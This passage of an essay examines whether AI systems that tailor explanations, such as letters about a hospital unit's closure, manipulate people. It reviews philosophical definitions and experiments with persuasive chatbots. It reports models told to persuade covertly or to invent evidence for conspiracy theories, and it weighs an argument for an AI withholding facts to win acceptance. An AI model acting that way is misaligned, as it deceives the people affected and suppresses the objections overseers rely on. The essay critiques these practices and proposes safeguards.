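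The authority could test the community letter by changing the facts. If the clinic were about to close too, would the system stop telling the councillor that her values favour the closure? If it would look for another argument that appeals to her, such as new jobs at the larger hospital, it is using her values only because they persuade her.

The word "reasons" is ambiguous here. It can refer to what the facts support, what a person's own beliefs support, what is good for her, or what is morally right. Jacques's own beliefs gave him a reason to die. Some harmless influences also seem to track no reasons at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which reveals little about how someone will look on an ordinary day. A defender of Gorin can fairly answer that interviewers expect smart clothes and allow for them, but this answer depends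 on both sides knowing what is going on, so openness matters again.

On Klenk's own theory, a manipulator chooses a way of influencing someone without caring whether it reveals reasons to them, but need not avoid reasons deliberately. *Interpersonal Manipulation* likewise looks at why a manipulator chooses a method, and treats any resulting false beliefs as a side effect. A salesman, for example, may not care whether his customer's beliefs end up true or false, so long as she buys. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he dropped the word because it suggested laziness, when manipulators may plan with great care.

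Klenk's theory suits AI systems because it does not require an intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out website designs and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It might settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended to manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, so they would have to find one in the people who built or used the algorithm. For Klenk, it matters only whether the selection process took any account of people's reasons.

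On his view, strangely, the simple letter is manipulative if the system picked it because it would win the most acceptance, but not if the system picked the same text because patients who read it can best explain the case for and against closure. The two systems will choose different letters once the clearest account is no longer the most persuasive, so the difference matters to everyone who receives the next letter, even if a patient holding this one could reasonably say it makes no difference to her.

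Kindness can also look like indifference to reasons. A nurse who lowers her voice to calm a frightened patient reveals no reasons to the patient. Klenk's theory can allow for this if the nurse does it to help the patient take in what she hears. If the nurse does it to get the patient to sign a form without reading it, the theory would rightly count it as manipulation.

These four definitions call for different evidence about the reassuring letter.

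| Definition | What someone would have to find out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Could the patient have guessed why the letter omits the journey? | Ask patients why they think the authority wrote it this way |
| Leading astray | Does the journey matter to her judgement, and how much fear do the facts justify? | Examine the closure itself, and argue about what is relevant |
| Failing to track reasons | Would the system have sent an equally soothing letter if the larger hospital were more dangerous? | Run it again with the death rates reversed |
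| Indifference to reasons | Did it pick the draft for clarity or for acceptance? | Read its instructions and find out what its training rewarded |

*An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, reviews the main attempts to define the term and raises the suspicion that no definition covers every case. Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often enough to identify which feature of an influence people object to and ask whether it is a problem. In the reassuring letter, that feature is the missing journey, which the authority can put back without settling on a definition.

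### Teaching and indoctrination

In *The Language of Education* (1960), the philosopher Israel Scheffler set a standard for teaching that goes beyond avoiding manipulation. He argued that teaching means submitting, at least at some points, to the pupil's independent judgement, her demand for reasons, and her sense of what makes an explanation adequate. A teacher who wants a pupil to believe something also tries to get her to believe it for the teacher's own reasons, as far as the pupil can grasp them.

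A good mathematics lesson fits this description. The pupil can ask why a step is valid, and if she finds a real gap in the proof, the teacher has to admit it. Parents teach small children not to hit people long before the children can follow an argument about it, which seems to be a counterexample. Scheffler answers much of this objection with the qualifier "at some points at least" and his allowance for what the pupil can grasp. Neither qualification excuses an explainer who withholds reasons from an adult who could follow them.

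Another objection is that some listeners have poor judgement. A patient might reject every statistic because she thinks all hospitals lie. But submitting to her judgement only means giving her the real reasons, answering her questions, and accepting that she may still disagree. The authority does not have to reopen the unit whenever she is unconvinced.

The simple letter could therefore begin to teach the councillor if she can ask about the hospitals' patients and get a straight answer. She cannot learn from the community letter why the unit closed, because the clinic was not among the authority's reasons, though she could learn about a consequence of the closure. The reassuring letter fails because the system wrote it to stop her from asking.

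Philosophers of education have also argued about what separates teaching from indoctrination. Some point to the teacher's aim. John White argued in 1967 that indoctrinating a child means trying to make her believe something so firmly that nothing will shake the belief. Others point to the method, such as drill or a ban on questions, but children learn multiplication tables by drill without being indoctrinated. Antony Flew emphasised content, especially doctrines that nobody knows to be true. Yet a teacher could surely indoctrinate pupils with a well-established theory such as evolution by punishing anyone who asked for evidence.

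Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena emphasised the outcome in 2009, connecting indoctrination with closed-minded belief. A teacher can do everything right and still have a dogmatic pupil, so the outcome alone does not prove that anybody did wrong, but it is useful to check. One letter about a hospital is unlikely to close anyone's mind, but a chatbot that answers every doubt for months might. The authority could give patients corrected death rates and see whether the ones who had talked to the chatbot still changed their minds.

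### Can someone exploit a listener for her own good?

Manipulation is a way of influencing a person. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of a person's weakness or dependence, and it can be done openly. In a 1903 English court case, a ship called the *Port Caledonia* had needed a tug to avoid a collision. The tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The court reduced the payment to £200. The ship was far better off with an expensive rope than with none, but the tug's master had still taken unfair advantage of the danger. In his 1996 book on exploitation, Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and gain from it.

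Someone can also manipulate a person without taking unfair advantage of her. Susser and colleagues imagine a woman who loves martinis but agrees that she should not spend the evening drinking. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends secretly steered her decision, even though they did not profit at her expense and steered her towards what she herself thought best. Others may find the verdict too strict, because the articles gave her relevant reasons to weigh for herself.

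The authority stands to benefit from reassuring the patient. Suppose the two hospitals treat equally sick patients, so the larger one really is safer. She had planned to object to the closure, but the letter convinces her that she will be safe at the larger hospital, and she drops her objection. Her belief is true, and moving there slightly improves her chance of surviving. But the authority has played on her anxiety to get a consultation with fewer objections. If she had known about the 40-minute journey, she might have accepted the closure but still demanded a free bus.

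A listener can therefore be exploited into a true belief that benefits her. Whether she gained and whether the authority took something unfairly are separate questions, as they were for the *Port Caledonia*. If the system would have sent her an equally reassuring letter about a more dangerous hospital, her belief is true only by luck, and she cannot rely on the next letter.

Some philosophers would object that the patient has little to complain about. Sarah Buss points out that people who are manipulated still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. Even on Gibert's view, the patient may have a complaint, because an authority that consults people about a closure plausibly owes them the facts they need to respond.

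Massimo Renzo defends a stricter view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would excuse the friend but still think it would have been better to help her openly. Renzo's explanation is that even a manipulator who wants only what she wants does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

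The helper is easier to defend in a case from Gorin. A severely depressed patient cannot bring herself to make the choice that her own considered judgement supports, so her doctor describes the options in a way that makes it easier. The doctor's framing replaces the reasoning that would normally lead her to that choice. Defending the doctor depends on knowing what she thinks when she is well. The authority's system has no record of its patient calmly deciding that she does not care about travel.

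### The defence that all speech is tailored

The best defence of tailoring begins with ordinary conversation, where people give different directions to a tourist and a taxi driver and nobody accuses them of manipulation. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy called this "audience design" in 1982. A speaker who ignored what her listeners knew would communicate less well without being any more honest.

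Defenders add that no neutral account exists. A letter has to mention deaths or survivors, and if it mentions both, one has to come first. Even the generic page was written for some reader, usually one as educated as its author. Giving everyone that page would inform the nurse but confuse the patient, so it would not treat them equally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument about neutrality with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway train and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for a job he wants, and deliberately bumps him out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. Similarly, the authority has to present its facts in some order, but it does not have to choose the order that will produce the fewest objections. It could give deaths and survivors together, or randomise which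 comes first.

The argument about education is stronger, and an explainer who takes equality seriously should accept it. It gives the authority a reason to adapt its letters until the patient can judge the plan to close the unit about as well as the nurse can. The authority could check this by asking both of them for the best argument against the closure. If the tailored letters made the patient more likely to accept the closure but left her unable to give such an argument, they would not have reduced the disadvantage that justified tailoring them.

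Critics of tailoring should also be careful not to assume that a choice they find hard to understand must be the result of manipulation. When two economists described many sales practices as manipulative, the writer Sarah Skwire suggested that they could not see why anyone would make the choices that customers made. An official makes a similar mistake if he assumes that an anxious patient could only have accepted the closure because the letter tricked her. The patient may have read about the journey and decided that 25 minutes do not matter much to her. Her decision alone does not show whether anyone misled her, so the authority would have to look at what she knew.

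The argument from audience design therefore supports the simple letter, as long as the patient can still raise the main objection. It can also support the community letter if the clinic appears alongside the things the councillor will dislike. It does not support the reassuring letter, because leaving out the journey does not make the rest easier to understand.

### An explainer who knows better

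The explainers discussed so far mostly wanted something for themselves. A harder case is an explainer who wants the listener to reach the truth and reasons far better than the listener does. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she withholds them. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what someone learns to help them avoid error.

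Anna may not be a manipulator under Klenk's theory, because she is not indifferent to Bob's reasons. She may not be one under Noggle's either, if her own standards are the ones that matter. She is one under the hidden-influence view, because Bob doesn't know what she is keeping from him. Scheffler's account of teaching explains the problem most directly, since Anna never lets Bob judge whether the facts she withholds matter.

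An AI system could make a stronger case for itself than Anna can. Suppose it has correctly worked out that the larger hospital is safer, even after allowing for differences between patients. The small unit performs 600 operations a year, and moving them to the larger hospital would save about six lives annually. The system also knows that if it mentions the differences between patients, many people will wrongly conclude that the death rates mean nothing. Their protests would delay the closure by six months and cause about three avoidable deaths. The argument is that because the closure is right, the system should give whichever explanation will get people to accept it soonest.

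This argument is strong, and appealing to people's right to know does not bring back the three patients. But the argument assumes the closure is correct in every respect. The system may be an excellent judge of surgical risk, but weighing that risk against travel is partly a value judgment, as it was for the doctor in the Montgomery case.

The argument also assumes that the system is right this time. Suppose it is right about 95 closures in every 100. If its letters persuade people to accept all 100, all five mistakes go ahead. If it sends plain letters instead, people might contest 20 of the closures, including four of the mistakes. A review that gets every case right would stop those four and delay 16 sound closures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the mistakes and delays are. If the system were right 999 times in 1,000, contesting its decisions would catch very few errors,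 and this objection would be much weaker.

Somebody would still have to know that the system was so reliable. Complaints from people like the nurse are one way an authority finds out that its figures are wrong. A system that talks everyone out of complaining makes its record look better without improving its decisions. A mistaken but equally confident system could use the same argument to justify the same letters.

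Better reasoning should also make honesty easier. If the system can identify exactly how the differences between patients would mislead people, it can explain that the authority adjusted for them and that the larger hospital still did better. When a full explanation would be too long or too hard for a patient, the system can tell her what it has left out and ask her to trust it, giving its record on past decisions. She may be glad to rely on it, but she would be doing so knowing that she has not seen the whole case.

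### What her acceptance shows

Even a correct decision may be illegitimate if the people who made it had no right to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund argued against rule by experts on the grounds that knowing better than everyone else what should happen does not give someone the right to command. He held that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept.

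In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher extended this argument to algorithms. He used the word algocracy for government that relies on algorithms to structure and make decisions. He argued that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms may produce better decisions while making them harder to take part in and understand. Danaher doubted that people could resist such systems, or find ways to keep up with them, without sacrificing other things they value.

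Danaher was mainly concerned with decisions that people cannot understand. Tailored explanations can make that problem harder to see, because the patient has received a friendly letter, feels she understands, and accepts the closure. The authority can then report that 90% of patients accepted its explanation, and an official seeing that figure might conclude that the decision has passed a test.

Whether tailoring has become exploitation depends on how easily people would have accepted a bad decision. Suppose patients receive letters explaining decisions about their care, and they have good reason to accept 50 of every 100 decisions. With plain letters, they accept 70% of those 50 and 20% of the others, which makes 35 good decisions and 10 bad ones. An accepted decision then has a 78% chance of being good. If patients with tailored letters accept 90% of both kinds, that chance is only 50%,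 the same as before anyone read a letter. Patients accept more decisions, but their acceptance no longer provides evidence of which decisions are good.

Gorin describes a doctor who gets this kind of acceptance. Ms Jackson is 90, has at most six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that is not life-threatening. Dr Rasmussin has already decided to keep the treatment for someone who will live long enough to benefit from it. To avoid a quarrel, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, knowing that she would still insist if he said that 90% survive. She "refuses" the treatment and remains on good terms with him. He may be right about how to use scarce treatment, but her refusal does nothing to justify his decision, because she never heard his real reason and so could not dispute it.

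Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation invalidates consent, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, raises a similar concern about the consent on which democratic government depends. A hospital closure differs somewhat from both cases because the authority does not need each patient's consent. On Estlund's view, what matters is whether people could reasonably accept the justification, not whether they did. But if the letters omit the real justification, people's replies don't show whether they could reasonably accept it.

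A defender of the superior explainer can reply that a decision's legitimacy depends on its results, so it does not matter what acceptance shows. That position is consistent, but the authority could then defend its letters only by the lives they save, and it would have to stop citing the patients' acceptance in support of the closure.

Putting results first is easiest to justify in an emergency. If the small unit were on fire, a nurse could tell the patient whatever would get her out of bed and explain fully afterwards. The authority, however, has months to plan a closure and is asking for the patient's view before the unit shuts.

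## Which safeguards work when tested

The health authority has months to plan the closure, so it has time to add safeguards to the system that explains it. It could tell the patient that the system tailored her letter to her, forbid the system to state anything false, let her correct her profile, or publish every letter. These measures guard against different abuses. Researchers have tested several of them and found that some popular ones do very little.

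### Telling people that a message is tailored

A patient who knows that the authority tailored a letter to her personality can allow for that, as she would for a salesman's commission. Most participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues wanted this kind of disclosure, but their preference doesn't show whether it protects anyone.

Carrella and colleagues tested pop-up warnings on political adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK. They recruited people with unusually high or low openness and showed each person five adverts that did not suit their personality and ten that did. Five of the ten matching adverts came with a warning, which stayed on the screen until the participant closed it. In the later two studies, the warning said that the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably an example of microtargeting. Participants then rated how persuasive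 they found each advert from 1 to 5.

| Study | Participants | Unmatched adverts | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The matched adverts kept most of their advantage in all three studies. The warning made a statistically significant difference only in the last one, and Carrella and colleagues consider even that difference negligible. But they counted anything up to 0.126 points as negligible, which is more than half of the advantage the warning was supposed to remove. Given the margin of error in the last study, the warning could have removed anywhere from almost none to about two-thirds of the advantage. The studies therefore show that a warning does not cancel the effect of matching, but it may reduce it.

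Participants may also have taken the pop-up as a recommendation, since it told them that the advert suited them. And they knew that the researchers had learned their personality from surveys they had filled in, which people mind less than secret tracking. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a similar result, in which telling people that a language model had written a message to fit their personality did not eliminate the message's effect. It adds that knowing about the personalisation does not give people what they need to resist the argument.

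### Telling people what the explainer wants

A notice can instead tell people what the sender is trying to achieve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label about AI-generated content, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions.

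The chatbot moved the first group by 12.6 points out of 100 and the second by 13.1, so the AI label made no meaningful difference. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI. In the group that read the instructions, the shift was 6.3 points. These participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Because the notice revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

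A much vaguer warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The results have not yet been peer reviewed.

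Shoppers seem harder to protect. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot steered people towards promoted products. When participants read an explicit warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, the chatbot still succeeded 55.5% of the time. That was 5.7 percentage points less than without them, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Shoppers may be harder to protect because they still have to choose a product even if they distrust the chatbot, and may know nothing else about it, whereas people already have political opinions to fall back on. If so, a warning would help the councillor more than the patient, who has no other source of information about the surgical unit.

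Even a warning that halves persuasion may not improve judgement. If it weakens an accurate letter as much as a misleading one, the patient becomes more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. Orchinik and Rand leave this to future research, though they did find that the warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

The authority could print the system's instructions at the top of each letter. Most people would find "We asked the system to explain the closure and answer your questions" reassuring and "We asked the system to reduce objections" alarming. If the authority would be embarrassed to print the instructions, it has a good reason to change them. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice depends on the honesty of the organisation that writes it, so somebody independent has to be able to check it against the instructions in use.

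### Teaching people to spot it

People can also learn to recognise targeting. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed 284 women ten adverts for beauty products, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked them which ones targeted their own personality. Some of the women had first filled in a short questionnaire about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. This group judged 90% of the adverts correctly, while women who had answered questions about technology instead judged 64% correctly.

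A second experiment tested the parts of this exercise separately. Filling in the questionnaire helped even without the feedback, but reading a description of extraversion did not. People apparently have to think about their own personality before they can see how an advert appeals to it.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured whether people could spot a targeted advert, not whether they could resist it. In experiments by Carrella and colleagues, pop-ups identified the targeted adverts for people, yet the adverts kept most of their advantage. The training tested by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also covered only one trait, which participants knew to look for. A system could tailor a letter to the patient's anxiety, her trust in doctors and her dislike of long texts all at once.

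### Allowing only true statements

Another safeguard could restrict the system instead of preparing the listener. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a simple restriction in experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it.

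When GPT-4o was free to make things up, it was about equally good at raising and lowering belief in the false theory. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. In another experiment, with 818 people, the instructions included a sentence limiting the model to accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.

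Part of the change came from the model failing to promote a theory when assigned to. This happened in about 15% of such conversations, often because the model began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the conversations where it failed, belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. An independent fact-checking model rated 5.9% of its supporting claims as false, down from 22.8%.

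Some models already behave this way without the instruction. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were free to invent evidence and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 had the same permission but mostly argued against the theories or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but don't always do so.

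Corrections also worked well. After a model had promoted a theory to participants, they learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims. Participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this safeguard requires someone to know which claims were false and to reach the people who heard them.

### Why true statements can still mislead

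An accuracy rule applies to each statement separately, but a listener forms her opinion from all of them together. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief by about 5 points under the accuracy rule and by 11 or 12 without it. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or imply a false conclusion by putting two true statements side by side, and a fact-checker would find no false sentence to flag.

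The reassuring letter works the same way, so a system limited to true statements could send it to the patient unchanged. The explainer in the mathematical example also reported test results truthfully, but gained agreement by choosing which test to tell each listener about.

Explanations of AI decisions leave a lot of room for this kind of selection. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou applied several explanation methods to one refused loan application. Each method was meant to find changes that would have led to approval, but their answers differed widely. By switching methods, a lender could get any feature of the application into the explanation. The lender could therefore hide discrimination behind a true statement about the applicant's income, as in the simpler loan refusal in the survey by Ahn and colleagues.

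Goethals and colleagues note that a complex model often has no single true reason for its decision, so even an honest bank has to choose which explanation to give. Having several to choose from can help both the bank and the applicant if they want the same thing, but when their interests conflict, the bank has an incentive to pick the one that suits it best.

The authority could limit this freedom by choosing one method of explanation for everybody before the system makes any decisions. It could also require every letter to include the most important fact against the closure, which would put the journey back into the patient's letter. Someone other than the explainer should decide which fact is the most important, because otherwise the explainer would still control which facts are selected.

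### Seeing and correcting the profile

A listener who can read the system's profile of her can find mistakes in it. A calm patient could correct an entry that classifies her as nervous, and an anxious patient could delete that entry even though it is accurate. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel that shows in real time what the model has inferred about the user's demographics. The user can change an inference and have the chatbot answer again.

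Nineteen people tried the chatbot and its panel while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The study examined how accurate the inferences were and how people felt about both tools. No one tried to persuade the participants of anything, so the study provides no evidence about whether the panel protects people from persuasion.

The button that produces a new answer may be more useful than the profile. The patient could change "little education" to "nurse" and see whether a missing fact appears. This would have exposed the problem Poole-Dayan and colleagues found, that models answered the same question worse when the user seemed less educated. She wouldn't need to know any psychology, because she would only have to compare two letters.

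Correcting a profile also makes it more useful to a dishonest explainer. And the profile does not show how the system will use the information. A patient who reads "worries easily" cannot tell whether the system will answer her worries first or hide the journey from her. She also needs to see the system's instructions or another version of the letter.

### Comparing versions

Every tailored letter could link to the generic page, the simplest alternative version, so that patients could check what the system had left out of theirs. Honest explainers would lose little persuasive power by including the link, because tailoring a message to a profile usually makes it only slightly more persuasive than a good generic one. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues argue that experiments on AI persuasion should include an untailored assistant for comparison and measure people's decisions.

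But a patient who trusts her letter has no reason to ask for another one. It would be safer to send everyone the generic page first and add a personal note beneath it, explaining terms or answering questions. The system could then adapt the note freely but could not remove the journey from anyone's letter. The generic page would still need an independent check, since a selective page would mislead everyone.

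Publishing every version lets people compare them without having to ask. This addresses a danger described in *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018), that a party could present itself to different voters as if it cared mainly about different issues. One voter might hear only about immigration and another only about schools, and neither would notice. The models of persuasion also support publishing, because the extra agreement gained from separate accounts disappeared when listeners compared the accounts.

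Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also see benefits in targeting. In their example, 20-year-old Alice ignores politics until she sees a party's advert about university funding among her friends' posts, then looks up the party's other policies. Publishing the adverts preserves this benefit because Alice still sees hers, and it lets journalists and rival parties compare her advert with the one her grandfather received.

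The authority could publish a count of which facts each kind of reader received. It could not publish the private letters as they are, because they may mention illnesses, and nobody would read 10,000 of them. If the longer journey appeared in 95% of the letters to calm patients but only 40% of the letters to anxious ones, anybody could see that something was wrong without knowing who had received which letter. Chatbot conversations are never quite the same, so the authority could instead let outsiders question the chatbot under invented profiles and publish what they find.

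### Making the explainer defend right and wrong decisions

All these safeguards restrict how an explainer works, but none shows whether its explanations help. Researchers can test this by having the explainer defend some decisions they know are right and some they know are wrong, and counting how often listeners agree. If listeners agree with 80% of the right decisions and 78% of the wrong ones, the explainer is persuading them without informing them. If they agree with 80% of the right decisions but only 35% of the wrong ones, the explanations are helping them judge.

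Listeners should also judge some decisions without being given an explanation. The figures in the table are invented. A judgement is correct if the listener accepts a right decision or rejects a wrong one.

| | Agreement with right decisions | Agreement with wrong decisions | Correct judgements if half the decisions are right | Correct judgements if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
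| Persuasive explainer | 80% | 78% | 51% | 74% |
| Helpful explainer | 80% | 35% | 72.5% | 78.5% |

The persuasive explainer makes people's judgement worse when half the decisions are right, but seems to improve it by 14 points when 90% are right. In the second case, someone who accepted every decision without reading anything would score 90%, so whatever raises agreement also raises the score. A test should therefore use equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, or report agreement with each kind separately.

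Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a general theory for such tests. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions, and define its behavioural value as

behavioural value = B − B₀

where B is the average score of people who receive the explanation and B₀ is the average score of people who do not. The score can be the share of correct judgements, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others, for example if accepting a dangerous closure is worse than delaying a safe one. In the column where half the decisions are right, the helpful explainer has a value of 12.5 points and the persuasive one a value of −9.

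Whether 12.5 points is a lot depends on how much people could have gained. Guo and colleagues measure this by imagining a perfectly rational person who uses all the available facts. Suppose she would judge 90% of the decisions correctly, compared with 50% if she knew only that half of them were right, so the facts add 40 points. People already reach 60% on their own, which leaves 30 points for an explanation to add, and the helpful explainer adds a little under half of that. If people already did nearly as well as the rational person, even an excellent explanation could add almost nothing.

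Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the facts of a case and the AI's prediction is worthless to a rational person who already has both. Real people can still benefit because they overlook things or combine them badly. The patient also lacks some of the facts, since she has never seen the authority's files, and her letter can include them or leave them out.

Real explanations often do poorly on tests of this kind. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies, which found that explaining an AI's advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's judgement raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the gain may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

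Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came close to running the right-and-wrong test. They gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but no style made their decisions more accurate. A further analysis suggested that this was because explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

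Explanations can look more effective if an experiment examines only good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but cautions that this does not show the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a right decision can come with a wrong explanation, so the test needs a third kind of case. If the larger hospital is safer but the letter claims that the authority closed the unit to save the clinic, the councillor would be correct to agree with the closure but still unable to say what would have kept the unit open. Researchers should therefore also ask listeners why the decision was made.

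Nobody can say for certain whether a closure is right, because that depends partly on how much travel matters. But the authority can plant factual mistakes in invented closures, such as death rates from the wrong hospital, and see whether patients object to those closures more often. The system should have the same instructions in the test as in real use. It passes if it points out the mistake when asked to defend the closure, even though it persuades nobody.

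The authority should also give the generic page the same test, to see whether tailoring increases agreement more for sound closures or for flawed ones. It should report results for anxious patients separately, because an explainer that exploits a small group can still do well on average.

### What European law requires

European Union law includes versions of several of these safeguards, though it would not bind a British health authority. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed their label to represent this rule, and the label had no meaningful effect on persuasion. The rule may still prevent people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but hardly anyone in their experiment had made that mistake.

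Article 5 of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only when the system's aim or effect is to seriously distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover the reassuring letter, because accepting a longer journey without objecting may not count as significant harm, and anxiety is not a listed weakness unless it amounts to a disability.

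Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A patient could use this right if such a system led a hospital to refuse her treatment. The right probably would not cover the closure of a hospital unit, because that is not a decision about any particular person.

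Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the main duties for the high-risk systems it covers until December 2027. The article is in a different part of the Act from those duties but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.

Data protection law already gives people a similar right. In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complicated formula would not. If the company claims that the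 explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

The ruling requires the explanation to describe the principles actually applied, so a company could not comply by presenting the customer's own criteria as its own, as the researchers did in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The ruling does less to stop a company from being selective about which true explanation it gives. As the loan example shows, there may be many changes that would have altered the result, and the company could still choose the least embarrassing one to report.

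The regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, goes further by providing for a public European archive of online political adverts, where people can compare what different voters saw. Most of the regulation has applied since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label and name their sponsor, and those targeted using personal data must also give recipients the main targeting criteria. Online campaigns may use personal data for targeting only if they collected it directly from the person and that person explicitly agreed to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or health.

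Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider this regulation's approach more promising than the AI label, but they note that the regulation does not govern chatbots. A campaign could therefore move its arguments from adverts into private conversations, where it would have to tell people that they are talking to an AI but not why the chatbot chose those arguments for them.
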